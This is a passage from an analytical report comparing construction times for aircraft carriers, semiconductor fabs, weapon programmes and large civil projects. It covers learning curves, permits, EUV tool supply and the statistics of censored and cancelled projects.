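| *George Washington* | 1986 | 1992 | 5.9 |
| *John C. Stennis* | 1991 | 1995 | 4.7 |
| *Harry S. Truman* | 1993 | 1998 | 4.7 |
| *Ronald Reagan* | 1998 | 2003 | 5.4 |
| *George H.W. Bush* | 2003 | 2009 | 5.3 |

The *Ford* took 7.7 years by the same measure. The *Kennedy*, whose keel was laid in August 2015, will have taken about 11.5 years by its delivery.

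Here repeat ships did take less time to build, with the eighth taking about two-thirds as long as the first. Practice probably explains only part of this. From the *Theodore Roosevelt* onwards, the yard assembled more of each ship from large prefabricated modules, and these figures exclude work done on modules before the keel is laid. The Navy also ordered the *Lincoln* and *Washington* as a pair, and then the *Stennis* and *Truman*, which gave the yard and its suppliers steady work. The last two ships were spaced further apart and took somewhat longer, though both included design changes.

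The Nimitz record does show that nuclear-powered ships of this size don't inherently need twelve or sixteen years. (In the Second World War American yards finished much simpler carriers in about a year or two.)

### British and Chinese carriers

Britain and China have also built large carriers in this period. China has not published when work on the *Fujian* began, and outside estimates range from about 2015 to 2018. A launch is hard to hide, so the time from launch to commissioning is a more reliable comparison.

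| Ship | First steel | Launched | Commissioned | Years from first steel | Years from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gerald R. Ford* | August 2005 | November 2013 | July 2017 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| *Queen Elizabeth* (UK) | July 2009 | July 2014 | December 2017 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| *Prince of Wales* (UK) | May 2011 | December 2017 | December 2019 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| *Fujian* (China) | Not published | June 2022 | November 2025 | Roughly 7–11 | 3.4 |

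The three lead ships took almost the same time from launch to commissioning. Most of the difference in total time between the *Ford* and the *Queen Elizabeth* came before launch.

The British ships are simpler. They displace about 65,000 tonnes, compared with about 100,000 for the *Ford*, and run on gas turbines and diesel engines. They carry the F-35B, which needs neither catapults nor arresting gear. Britain could probably have built them sooner, since the government slowed the programme in 2008 to postpone spending.

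Six British yards built sections of the *Queen Elizabeth*, and workers joined the sections in a dock at Rosyth in Scotland. This spread out much of the work, but both ships needed the same dock, so assembly of the *Prince of Wales* started only after the *Queen Elizabeth* had floated out. The *Prince of Wales* took as long as the *Queen Elizabeth* measured from first steel, but much less time measured from launch, which suggests that it was more complete when it entered the water.

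The *Fujian* is a closer match for the *Ford* in that it also has electromagnetic catapults. It displaces around 80,000 tonnes and has conventional engines, so its builders didn't have to install or test reactors. The 3.4 years is impressive because China had never put a catapult of any kind on an operational carrier before.

But commissioning may not mean the same thing in each country. The *Ford* reached IOC more than four years after commissioning, and Britain declared its carrier force ready for operations about three years after commissioning. China has not published an equivalent date for the *Fujian*, its labour hours or the failure rate of its catapults. If the ship had elevator trouble like the *Ford*'s, outsiders might never hear of it. The British and American records look much worse partly because auditors publish what went wrong.

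### The learning curve

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright described a regularity in aircraft production. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour needed per aircraft fell by about the same percentage. This relation is called the learning curve, and engineers usually write it as:

hours for unit *n* = hours for unit 1 × *n*^(−*b*)

The exponent *b* sets how quickly labour falls. If labour per ship falls 10% with each doubling of the number built, *b* is about 0.15. Starting from the *Ford*'s 49.9 million hours, the second ship would then need 44.9 million, the fourth 40.4 million and the sixth about 38 million. The 10% is only an illustration and may be too high for carriers. Francis reported that the largest saving from one carrier to the next had been 3.2 million hours, about 6% of the *Ford*'s total. In its budget for the *Kennedy*, the Navy assumed a saving of more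 than 9 million hours, or at least 18%.

Judging by cost, the yard seems to have fallen short of that target. The Navy expected to build the *Kennedy* for $11.5 billion, and the estimate is now $13.2 billion. That is still slightly less than the *Ford* cost, despite years of inflation, so the yard probably did learn something.

Savings on the learning curve depend on the number of units built, and few carriers are built. The Navy expects the sixth Ford-class ship in March 2043, 38 years after the yard cut steel for the first. Six ships amount to about two and a half doublings of output, while Lockheed Martin had completed almost ten doublings by its 990th F-35. If each doubling cut labour per unit by 10%, the 990th F-35 would take about 65% less labour than the first, and the sixth carrier about 24% less.

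The timing of carrier orders makes learning harder still. If the second ship starts soon after the first, as the *Kennedy* did, the yard repeats mistakes before it discovers them. If the gap is long, experienced workers retire and suppliers turn to other products. The Navy procured the *Doris Miller* in fiscal year 2019 and, under its 2025 plan, would not procure the next carrier until 2030. The design may also have changed by then. *The future aircraft carrier USS Kennedy is inching closer to being ready* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is considering major changes to later ships of the class, and workers would have to learn any new parts from the beginning.

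Saving labor hours also doesn't necessarily shorten construction, since the work saved may not be on the critical path. American destroyers show that long practice doesn't prevent delays. The two yards that build the Arleigh Burke class have delivered 76 ships, more than six doublings of cumulative output. Yet in June 2025 the Navy estimated that some ships of the latest version were up to 55 months behind schedule. Contractors blamed suppliers, frequent design changes and the difficulty of hiring enough people at current wages.

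AI and robots could remove some of these obstacles. Software could pass a lesson from one yard to all the others immediately, and an automated yard wouldn't lose experience to retirements between ships. But it would still have little experience when building the first few units of something very large and new. An automated builder would learn much faster from products it makes by the thousand, perhaps including the robots it uses.

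## Construction records of semiconductor fabs

Companies around the world built about 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020, following much the same steps each time, while Newport News finishes a carrier every few years at best. Averages are therefore more meaningful for fabs than for carriers, and it is easier to see which steps take longest.

### How companies build a fab

A fab makes chips by building up microscopic structures on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. Dust, vibration or a slight change in temperature can spoil these structures, so much of the building exists to keep one floor clean and stable. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes four levels, with wafers travelling through the cleanroom, fans above it filtering the air, and two levels below holding pumps, electrical equipment, pipes and chillers. Intel says such a plant takes three to five years to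 complete.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Site and permits | The company secures land, power, water and official approvals |
| Shell | Builders put up the structure and the main utilities |
| Cleanroom | Crews seal the space, filter the air and run pipes to where each machine will stand |
| Tool installation | Crews move in the process machines, known as tools, and connect them |
| Qualification | Engineers run test wafers until the line works reliably |
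| Ramp | Staff raise output and the share of good chips to the planned level |

The choice of site depends heavily on utilities. According to VerWey, a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and the most advanced ones can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

Trent Wachsnicht, an executive at the American builder JE Dunn, describes the later stages in *Closing The Loop* (2022). Work on the shell ends when fans can keep the air pressure inside higher than outside, so that dust can't drift in. Crews then install the pipes that link the main utilities to the machines. They often mount the pipes on racks in a workshop first and bring the racks to the site. Every connection point must pass a quality check before its machine arrives.

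A large fab has up to 2,000 tools. Each needs dozens of connections for power, gases, chemicals, water, exhaust and data, for a total of well over 100,000, according to Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real*. For safety, crews connect each tool to power and some gases first, then to chemicals, and last to the toxic and highly flammable gases.

Qualifying a new line is slow partly because making a chip is slow. A wafer typically spends around three months in an advanced fab. Engineers can test individual steps sooner, but a complete trial of the line takes about that long, however quickly they can analyse the results. Customers also have to check that the line makes their own designs correctly. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) reports that qualifying and ramping a line can take up to a year once the tools are in place.

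Many of these steps can overlap. Builders can pour foundations while engineers are still designing the upper floors, and suppliers can make tools and pipe racks while the shell goes up. A company can start installing tools in one part of the cleanroom while crews finish another. But a tool can't move in until its own area is clean, and no wafer can complete the process until every type of tool it needs is working. Wachsnicht says builders often bring in the installation team too late, then discover that the building doesn't provide what the tools require. Better planning could avoid such delays without making anyone work faster.

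### The average for 635 fabs

VerWey found that fabs worldwide took an average of 682 days, or just over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The regional averages are fairly similar.

| Region | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| The Americas | 736 | 24 |
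| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

Fabs in the slowest region took, on average, only a third longer to build than those in the fastest. The records of fighters and carriers contain no range this narrow, probably because most fab projects copied a kind of plant that somebody had already built. Regional averages hide differences between individual projects, though, and VerWey doesn't report how much those projects varied.

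Articles often give the 736 days as the figure for the United States, as TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) does, but that figure covers all of the Americas. The average for the United States alone rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 14 fabs in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

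VerWey partly blames permits for America's slowness, but he counts from the start of construction, so permits that companies obtain before then can't have caused the increase to 918 days. American contractors may also have slowed down because they had fewer fabs to build and so got less practice, though Taiwan's record doesn't fit this explanation well. Taiwan built about the same number of fabs in each decade, yet its average construction time rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642.

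A fab's size seems to have little effect on how long it takes to build. VerWey looked separately at fabs able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month. The 32 in China took 655 days on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. Those in Taiwan took 731 days, more than the average for all Taiwanese fabs, but there were only a few of them. Builders can put more workers on a bigger site if they can hire enough of them.

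The data come from SEMI, an industry association. The OECD, which uses SEMI data in its own database of fabs, counts a fab as in production from "first silicon", the first wafers that go through the whole line to test it. If VerWey's dates follow the same rule, his 682 days leave out most of the ramp-up to volume production. The OECD also warns that commercial fab data rely partly on estimates and that coverage of China is poor.

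### Why another source shows a much wider gap

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, says a fab takes twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, but VerWey's averages for the Americas and Taiwan differ by only an eighth. *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, from Tom's Hardware, gives Exyte's estimate for each stage in months.

| Region | Permits and design | Construction starts after | Construction lasts | Total |
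|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The two sources are more consistent than they appear. In the next table, the first two rows use VerWey's data and the last two use Exyte's.

| What the figures cover | US (months) | Taiwan (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
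| Construction to production, 1990–2020 (all the Americas) | 24.2 | 21.5 | 1.13 |
| Construction to production, 2010–2020 | 30.2 | 21.1 | 1.43 |
| Construction only | 24 | 13 | 1.85 |
| Permits, design and construction | 38 | 19 | 2.00 |

Much of the difference comes from the periods they cover. VerWey's thirty-year average includes the 1990s, when American fabs were built quickly, while Exyte's figures are recent.

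Where the count ends probably matters about as much. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* counts Taiwan's 19 months up to "handover", when the builder passes the plant to its owner. VerWey counts until production. His figures for the 2010s are longer than Exyte's construction times by about six months in the United States and eight in Taiwan, as one would expect if owners in both countries then needed a similar time to install and test tools. Leaving out a stage that takes equally long in both countries increases the ratio of American to Taiwanese times. This is only a likely explanation, because Exyte's public figures don't include a list of projects, and Semiconductor Digest describes the American 38 months as lasting until wafer production can start.

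By Exyte's figures, American companies would take 11 months longer than Taiwanese ones to build a fab even if they could start construction as soon. Permits and early design add eight months to that gap but hardly change the ratio of American to Taiwanese times.

Exyte has a commercial reason to stress how slow Western projects are. It sells the remedy it recommends, "virtual commissioning", which uses a digital model of the plant to help engineers find faults before construction. Its figures are also rather loose. The same article says that building in the United States can cost twice as much as in Taiwan, and that building in the West costs "at least 50 percent more" than in Asia. But the company has worked on nearly 300 fabs, so it should know how long they take.

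Exyte attributes Taiwan's speed mostly to its crews, who work around the clock and have built so many fabs that their drawings can leave out half the detail a Western crew would need. Robots could work through the night anywhere, and software could give every site the same experience. If Exyte is right about the causes, those changes might bring a 24-month construction job closer to 13 months. By themselves, they wouldn't much shorten the time owners spend installing and qualifying tools.

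### Permits

How long permits delay a project depends on which ones it needs. VerWey cites an average of 4.5 years for full federal environmental reviews between 2010 and 2018, more than twice as long as it takes to build a fab. But that average covers 1,276 reviews of all kinds of projects, and a fab needs one only if the government's involvement makes it a "major federal action". In 2021, there was concern that federal subsidies would trigger these reviews and delay the construction they were meant to speed up. Congress exempted certain subsidised fabs in 2024.

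Air pollution permits affect more projects, and for some large plants they have taken 12 to 18 months. They can also delay a fab after it opens, because a company may need a new permit when it changes its equipment. Intel avoided this at a plant in Oregon with a flexible permit that capped total emissions. The company made 150 to 200 changes without asking for approval each time, which saved hundreds of working days.

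Governments can do much of this work before a company arrives. Singapore offers chipmakers plots that already have power and roads, as well as finished buildings with chilled water and gas supplies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started work on its third Arizona fab within hours of receiving a permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. Its builders were evidently ready, so in that case the permit was on the critical path.

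### Recent projects

Four sites show how long the stages take together, and how often something other than construction determines when a fab opens. The expected dates for Intel and Samsung are the ones the companies gave in 2025.

| Fab | Announced | Construction began | Original target | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | April 2021 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
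| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | 2022 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 (expected) |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | November 2021 | April 2022 | Late 2024 | December 2024 |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030–31 (expected) |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2022 | Second half of 2024 | 2026 (expected) |

#### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC moved the first tools into its first Arizona fab in December 2022, 20 months after construction began. It then took two more years to reach volume production. In 2023 the company postponed production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, but production began in the last quarter of 2024.

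Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* says that TSMC's Arizona fab took nearly five years to build, and blames labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. That figure presumably counts from the announcement in 2020. From the start of construction, the fab took about three and a half years, almost twice VerWey's worldwide average, but it still narrowly met its original target of 2024. Its yields (the share of chips that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

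In December 2022, TSMC planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026. By 2024 the official date was 2028, according to NIST, the federal agency that handled the subsidies. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the building was complete, but TSMC didn't expect to move in tools until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

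The building went up in a little over two years and then stood without tools for about a year and a half. Crews may have spent some of that time fitting out the cleanroom. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that in January 2026 TSMC moved production up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. If stronger demand could bring the date forward, building work probably wasn't the main reason for the gap.

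Tom's Hardware cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that TSMC planned to build its later Arizona fabs in about two years each, close to its pace in Taiwan, though the company hadn't confirmed this. The third fab seems to be going up more slowly. Construction began in April 2025, and Chen dates the tool move-in to September 2027, 29 months later, compared with 20 months for the first fab. TSMC may be timing the third fab to the arrival of a newer manufacturing process, so the longer schedule doesn't prove that its builders failed to learn from the first.

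TSMC suggested in April 2025 that construction of the fourth fab would start that year, but in July 2026 the site was still being prepared. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that work on the fifth began on 4 December 2026, with no production date announced. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion since 2020. Most of the extra capacity will come from working on several fabs at once, since none of them is being built much faster.

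#### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC opened its plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in February 2024, only 22 months after construction began. Contractors worked day and night, and the Japanese government approved a large subsidy within the first few months of construction. Many articles compared the plant with TSMC's delayed one in Arizona.

Kumamoto didn't reach volume production until December 2024, after its opening ceremony. That was 32 months after construction began and in the same quarter as Arizona. Measured from the start of construction, Kumamoto was still about 11 months faster. Part of the difference may be because it makes older kinds of chips, which need fewer steps and simpler tools.

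#### Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Texas

Intel's Ohio fab is at least five years behind its original production date, but most of the delay had little to do with construction. In 2022 Intel put off the groundbreaking ceremony while Congress argued over subsidies for chipmakers. By early 2024 it had moved production from 2025 to the end of 2026. Then its sales and finances worsened, and in February 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. That July it slowed construction again to match demand. The project's total of eight or nine years is mostly due to Intel's finances, so it is poor evidence of how long a fab takes to build.

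Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, was also delayed, first by a lack of money and then by a lack of customers. TrendForce reported in February 2024 that production had slipped to 2025 because Samsung hadn't received its subsidy. Later that year the date moved to 2026. By mid-2025 the building was nearly done, but Samsung was reportedly holding back on equipment because it had too few customers. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips, and Samsung resumed preparing the plant for production.

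Waiting for demand makes sense for a company, because tools make up most of a fab's cost and lose value quickly. An AI system aiming for as much capacity as possible might not wait, so projects whose owners were in a hurry, such as Kumamoto and the first Arizona fab, are a better guide to its speed. They took two and a half to three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production.

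### Terafab

Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, are trying to build faster with their Terafab project, which has two sites in Texas. Construction began in April 2026 at Tesla's campus in Austin, and the main production plant is to follow in Grimes County, near Houston, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. The Grimes County plans cover more than 100 million square feet. Stimson (2026) reported in *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* that Musk says the plant will be the largest building on Earth.

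The visible work so far is mostly groundwork and foundations. In early August, Tyson (2026), in *Drone flyover reveals rapid progress at Elon Musk’s new ATCF chip fab*, reported that groundwork had sped up at a site meant to make processors and memory and package them in one place. Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, reported that by late September builders had poured concrete foundations, prepared the reinforcing steel for the next sections and cleared more land.

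*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) reports a target of making test chips in 2027. A fab that began construction in April 2026 and took VerWey's worldwide average of 682 days would start production in February 2028. At the American average for the 2010s, it would start in October 2028. The target is ambitious but not absurd for a small experimental line. Meeting it would be little evidence of when the plant in Grimes County could produce chips in quantity.

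Exyte says that during the pandemic it moved the first tool into an expansion of GlobalFoundries' plant in Singapore just 12 months after driving the first foundation pile. GlobalFoundries opened the expanded plant more than a year after the first tool was moved in.

Terafab's tool deliveries may not match its building schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* says the tool is due in mid-2027 and could sit idle until the experimental plant is ready. If it arrives on time, Terafab will have about six months to install it and use it to make a test chip before the end of the year. A wafer can take three months to go through a complete line, so there will be very little time to correct mistakes unless the first test chips use a simpler process.

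### The machines took longer than the building

Terafab is waiting for a machine that uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip. The machine took more than thirty years to develop.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese company NTT presents the first images |
| 1997 | A group led by Intel starts to fund development at three American national laboratories |
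| 2006 | ASML ships two prototype machines to research centres |
| 2010 | ASML ships the first machine meant to prepare for production |
| 2018–19 | Samsung and TSMC start using EUV in volume production |

The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that used in the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, the share that remains is:

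0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

The light source therefore has to be very powerful. ASML's machines make the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser, about 50,000 times a second. In the early 2010s the sources produced roughly 10 watts of usable light, but chipmakers needed about 250 watts to process wafers at a reasonable speed. Engineers took most of the decade to reach that level. They also had to develop mirrors, light-sensitive coatings and the masks that carry the chip's pattern. Better design software might have saved some of that time, but much of the work was building hardware, running it and finding out why it failed.

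EUV took about 22 years to get from the 1997 programme to volume production, and VerWey's average for fabs leaves out that development time. The F-35 happened to take about as long to get from its development contract to full-rate approval.

A builder who only wants more fabs of today's kind doesn't have to repeat those decades, but does need EUV machines, which only ASML sells. ASML recorded sales of roughly 40 to 55 of them a year between 2021 and 2024. If a large fab needs 20 (a round number for illustration), 50 machines a year would equip two and a half fabs. Doubling the number of construction crews would then add buildings without the machines to equip them. ASML can expand, but its specialised suppliers would have to expand too, above all the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

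New sources of raw materials can take even longer to develop. VerWey cites a 2021 White House report that gives at least ten years, not counting permits, as a reasonable benchmark for developing a new source of a critical mineral. Chipmakers need tungsten, for example, which Intel buys from refiners in eight countries. Existing mines and stockpiles can support some growth, but a very large expansion of chipmaking might have to wait for new mines.

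## Statistics on large sets of projects

Larger sets of projects can show whether the F-35 and the *Ford* were typical, but only if the averages account for unfinished and abandoned projects, and many averages don't.

### The Pentagon's current programmes

GAO's assessment of July 2026 covers 75 major weapon programmes, which divide as follows.

| Group | Programmes | Average time from programme start to IOC |
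|---|---|---|
| Reached IOC | 43 | 132 months (11.0 years) |
| Planned IOC date | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years), forecast |
| No reported date, or a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

GAO's headline is that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years. Only the 17 unfinished programmes match that figure, and theirs is a forecast. Combining them with the 43 that reached IOC gives a lower average:

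(43 × 132 + 17 × 149) ÷ 60 ≈ 137 months, or 11.4 years

For comparison with a programme that has reached IOC, such as the F-35, 11 years is the better figure.

The 12-year figure also doesn't mean that these programmes are 12 years late, though it is easy to misread that way because GAO's summary gives it right after a sentence about schedule delays. Of the 32 programmes that GAO examined most closely, only two officially postponed IOC by more than a year in the latest review. Another eight postponed tests or decisions that must come before IOC, so more delays are likely.

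An average of 17 programmes also depends heavily on a few of them. Fifteen of the 17 seem to be among the programmes GAO examined closely, and those 15 are expected to take about 11 years on average. If so, the other two must be expected to take roughly 20 years or more, which raises the average of all 17 by about a year.

### Programmes missing from the average

Statisticians call a duration censored when they know only part of it, for example that a programme has run for 13 years and isn't finished. Leaving out censored cases usually makes the average too short, because slow programmes are more likely to be unfinished when the data are collected.

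If the six programmes still working out new IOC dates each took 20 years, adding them to the 17 would raise the forecast average from 12.4 years to 14.4. GAO also expects the average to rise.

Cancelling slow programmes can make a portfolio look faster even if no programme in it speeds up, because cancelled programmes never count towards the average time to IOC. GAO lists three programmes reported to have been terminated or to face possible termination soon. The Army's M-10 Booker, a light tank, had spent more than seven years in development, and the Constellation frigate more than five. OCX, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, had taken over 13 years and cost more than $7 billion. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, but the Pentagon had not decided by March 2026.

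Including cancelled programmes in the average wouldn't solve the problem. The Booker's seven years would lower the average, but they only measure how long the Army ran the programme before cancelling it.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle unfinished projects, includes each project for as long as it was observed. In an invented example of five programmes, three finish after 6, 8 and 12 years, and the other two are still unfinished after 7 and 13 years.

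| Years since start | Programmes still under observation | Finish that year | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

The share of programmes still unfinished first falls below half at 12 years, so the estimated median is 12 years. The median of the three finished programmes is only eight. The method assumes that programmes whose completion is not observed would have finished about as quickly as the others. That is reasonable for a programme that started recently, but doubtful for one cancelled because it was going badly.

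Tate argues that whether to include cancelled programmes in the statistics depends on the question. A programme that proved unaffordable or technically impossible is little help in estimating how long a feasible one takes, but it does matter when measuring how long an army waits for something it needs. The US Army began trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter in 1985 and was still trying in 2016.

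### Have weapon programmes become slower?

Greenwalt and Patt conclude in Hudson Institute's *Competing in Time* that new American weapons take about twice as long as they did in the 1950s. Tate found no general slowdown, and neither did Dwyer in a 2020 CSIS study, *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things.

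| | Hudson Institute | Tate | Dwyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | New military capabilities, including ships and aircraft | About 100 programmes and parts of programmes | Over 200 programmes, upgrades and variants |
| Period | From before 1961 | IOC since the late 1980s | Started since the early 1960s |
| Clock starts | Origin of the concept | Usually the formal start of development | Formal start of development or production |
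| Clock stops | First fielding | IOC or equivalent | IOC or equivalent |
| Typical time | About 5 years before 1961, over 10 now | Median about 8 years | Median 6.6 years, mean 6.9 |
| Trend | Steadily slower | Flat, except among the costliest | Flat among completed programmes |

Greenwalt and Patt count the years before a programme formally exists. They blame much of the slowdown on the planning and budgeting system that the Pentagon adopted in 1961 under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. A new programme typically waits more than two years to get into the budget, and neither Tate nor Dwyer would normally count that wait. But the origin of a concept is much harder to date than a formal decision, so Greenwalt and Patt's figures depend more on judgement.

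Dwyer's figures are lower partly because she counts upgrades and variants separately, to capture the benefit of fielding a system in steps. Upgrades often skip development and start at the production decision, so they tend to be quick. If the Pentagon now relies more on upgrades, the overall median could stay flat while new designs get slower. Dwyer's data also begin after McNamara's reforms, so they can't show whether programmes were faster before then.

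Censoring may also hide a slowdown. Dwyer looked for a trend in how long completed programmes took, by the year they started. But any programme that started in 2012 and took more than eight years was still running in 2020, so it was left out. Because young programmes have optimistic forecasts, her averages include unfinished programmes only if they started before fiscal year 2015. These unfinished programmes were expected to take longer than the completed ones had. Dwyer suggests that the Pentagon may now have more extremely slow programmes than it used to.

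Tate sorted programmes by the year they reached IOC, which largely avoids this problem. His median was flat too, but cycle times rose among the programmes with the biggest procurement budgets. Together, the studies suggest that the typical programme has not slowed since the 1980s but that the most expensive ones have. It is also plausible that new ships and aircraft went from idea to first use faster in the 1950s, when they were much simpler.

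Government procedures can't be the whole explanation. According to figures Dwyer cites from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developing a commercial aircraft took about four years in 1965 and has more recently taken about seven. Development time for commercial vehicles fell from about seven years to two. These rough benchmarks suggest that long development times are not inevitable or limited to the military.

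Dwyer's 6.9 years is also well below GAO's 11. She counts upgrades and variants separately, which probably explains some of the gap, although GAO's list contains upgrades too. The rest may arise because GAO's list covers only current programmes, and slow programmes stay on it longer. If the Pentagon started one four-year programme and one twelve-year programme every year, the average new programme would take eight years. But on any given day, four short programmes and twelve long ones would be under way, and their average would be ten years.

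The F-35 took 14 years to go from development contract to the Marines' IOC. That is more than twice Dwyer's average of 6.6 years for aircraft, but only about a quarter longer than GAO's average. A new aircraft this complicated should probably be compared with the slower programmes in Dwyer's data, and by that standard the F-35 was slow but not extraordinary.

### Large civil projects

The best-known data on civil projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who researches project management at Oxford and Copenhagen. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) describes a database of more than 16,000 projects of 23 types. The average time from the final investment decision to going live ranges from one to 14 years, depending on the type.

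Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) compared how far different types of projects overran their schedules, counting from the decision to build to the start of operations. They did this for a Canadian inquiry into the Muskrat Falls dam, in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*.

| Type | Projects | Average schedule overrun | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% |
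| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 12% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 22% | 50% |
| Bridges | 51 | 23% | 74% |
| Coal, gas and oil power | 124 | 36% | 76% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% |
| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% |
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% |

A solar farm can finish on time because its builders are fast or because they scheduled plenty of time. For dams, Flyvbjerg and Budzier also give durations, with a median of seven years and a mean of 8.3.

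An average overrun can also hide a few very late projects. Only 12% of the transmission projects, about six out of 50, were late. For the average of all 50 to reach 8%, those six must have overrun by about two-thirds or more. Penguin Random House's page for *How Big Things Get Done*, a book Flyvbjerg co-wrote, reports that 92% of megaprojects run over budget, over schedule or both, but doesn't give the size of the overruns.

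#### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg's team often describes the tail with a power law:

share of projects with an overrun above *x* = *C* × *x*^(−*k*)

Here *x* is the actual result divided by the planned one, and *C* is a constant. Doubling *x* halves the share of projects that exceed it if *k* is 1, and cuts that share to a quarter if *k* is 2. When *k* is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the sample average doesn't converge as researchers add projects, because new extreme cases keep raising it.

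Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate *k* at 0.97 for costs across 19 of their 23 project types combined. Schedules seem to be less extreme. In a set of computing projects, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found an exponent one higher for schedules than for costs, so each doubling of *x* divides the share of projects beyond it by twice as much for schedules as for costs. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) also found a thinner tail for schedules than for costs.

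Long delays are still common. About a fifth of the nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) took more than twice as long as planned. The typical dam in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data took 27% longer than planned, and the worst took five times its planned time. Schedule tails look thinner, perhaps partly because an owner can abandon a project before it becomes twenty years late.

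#### How the sample was gathered

Flyvbjerg's projects are not a random sample. For an early version of the data, his team considered every project it could get figures for. According to *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013), the team found 343 projects and rejected 85 because their data were not good enough. Owners often keep final costs private because overruns are embarrassing.

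Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this makes their results too favourable, because organisations that keep good records and share them are probably better run than most. But the bias could also go the other way, because some of the data comes from auditors and academic researchers, who may be more likely to study projects that have gone wrong. Abandoned projects are also missing. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) points out that a project that never happened has no final cost to compare with the estimate.

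Researchers also disagree about how to interpret overruns. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) contrasts Flyvbjerg, who emphasises optimism and deception, with Peter Love of Curtin University, who puts more weight on changes to the project. If a railway gains three stations after approval, its original schedule was for a different railway. Counting from the final investment decision reduces this problem, but owners can still change their plans later.

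The database's 23 project types do not include factories, which is a more basic limitation for estimates of industrial capacity. Of the 11,011 projects with comparable cost data, almost half are IT projects and another fifth are roads, so an average across all of them would mostly describe IT projects and roads.

### Ordinary factories

Economists have measured how long companies take to build ordinary plants because this time affects how quickly investment responds to demand. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, collected newspaper and trade journal reports on plants built by listed companies. In most industries, a new plant took about two years on average from announcement to the end of construction. The size of the project and the state of the economy generally made little difference. Only 9% of the companies delayed or abandoned their projects, though companies may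 publicise a new plant more eagerly than a delay.

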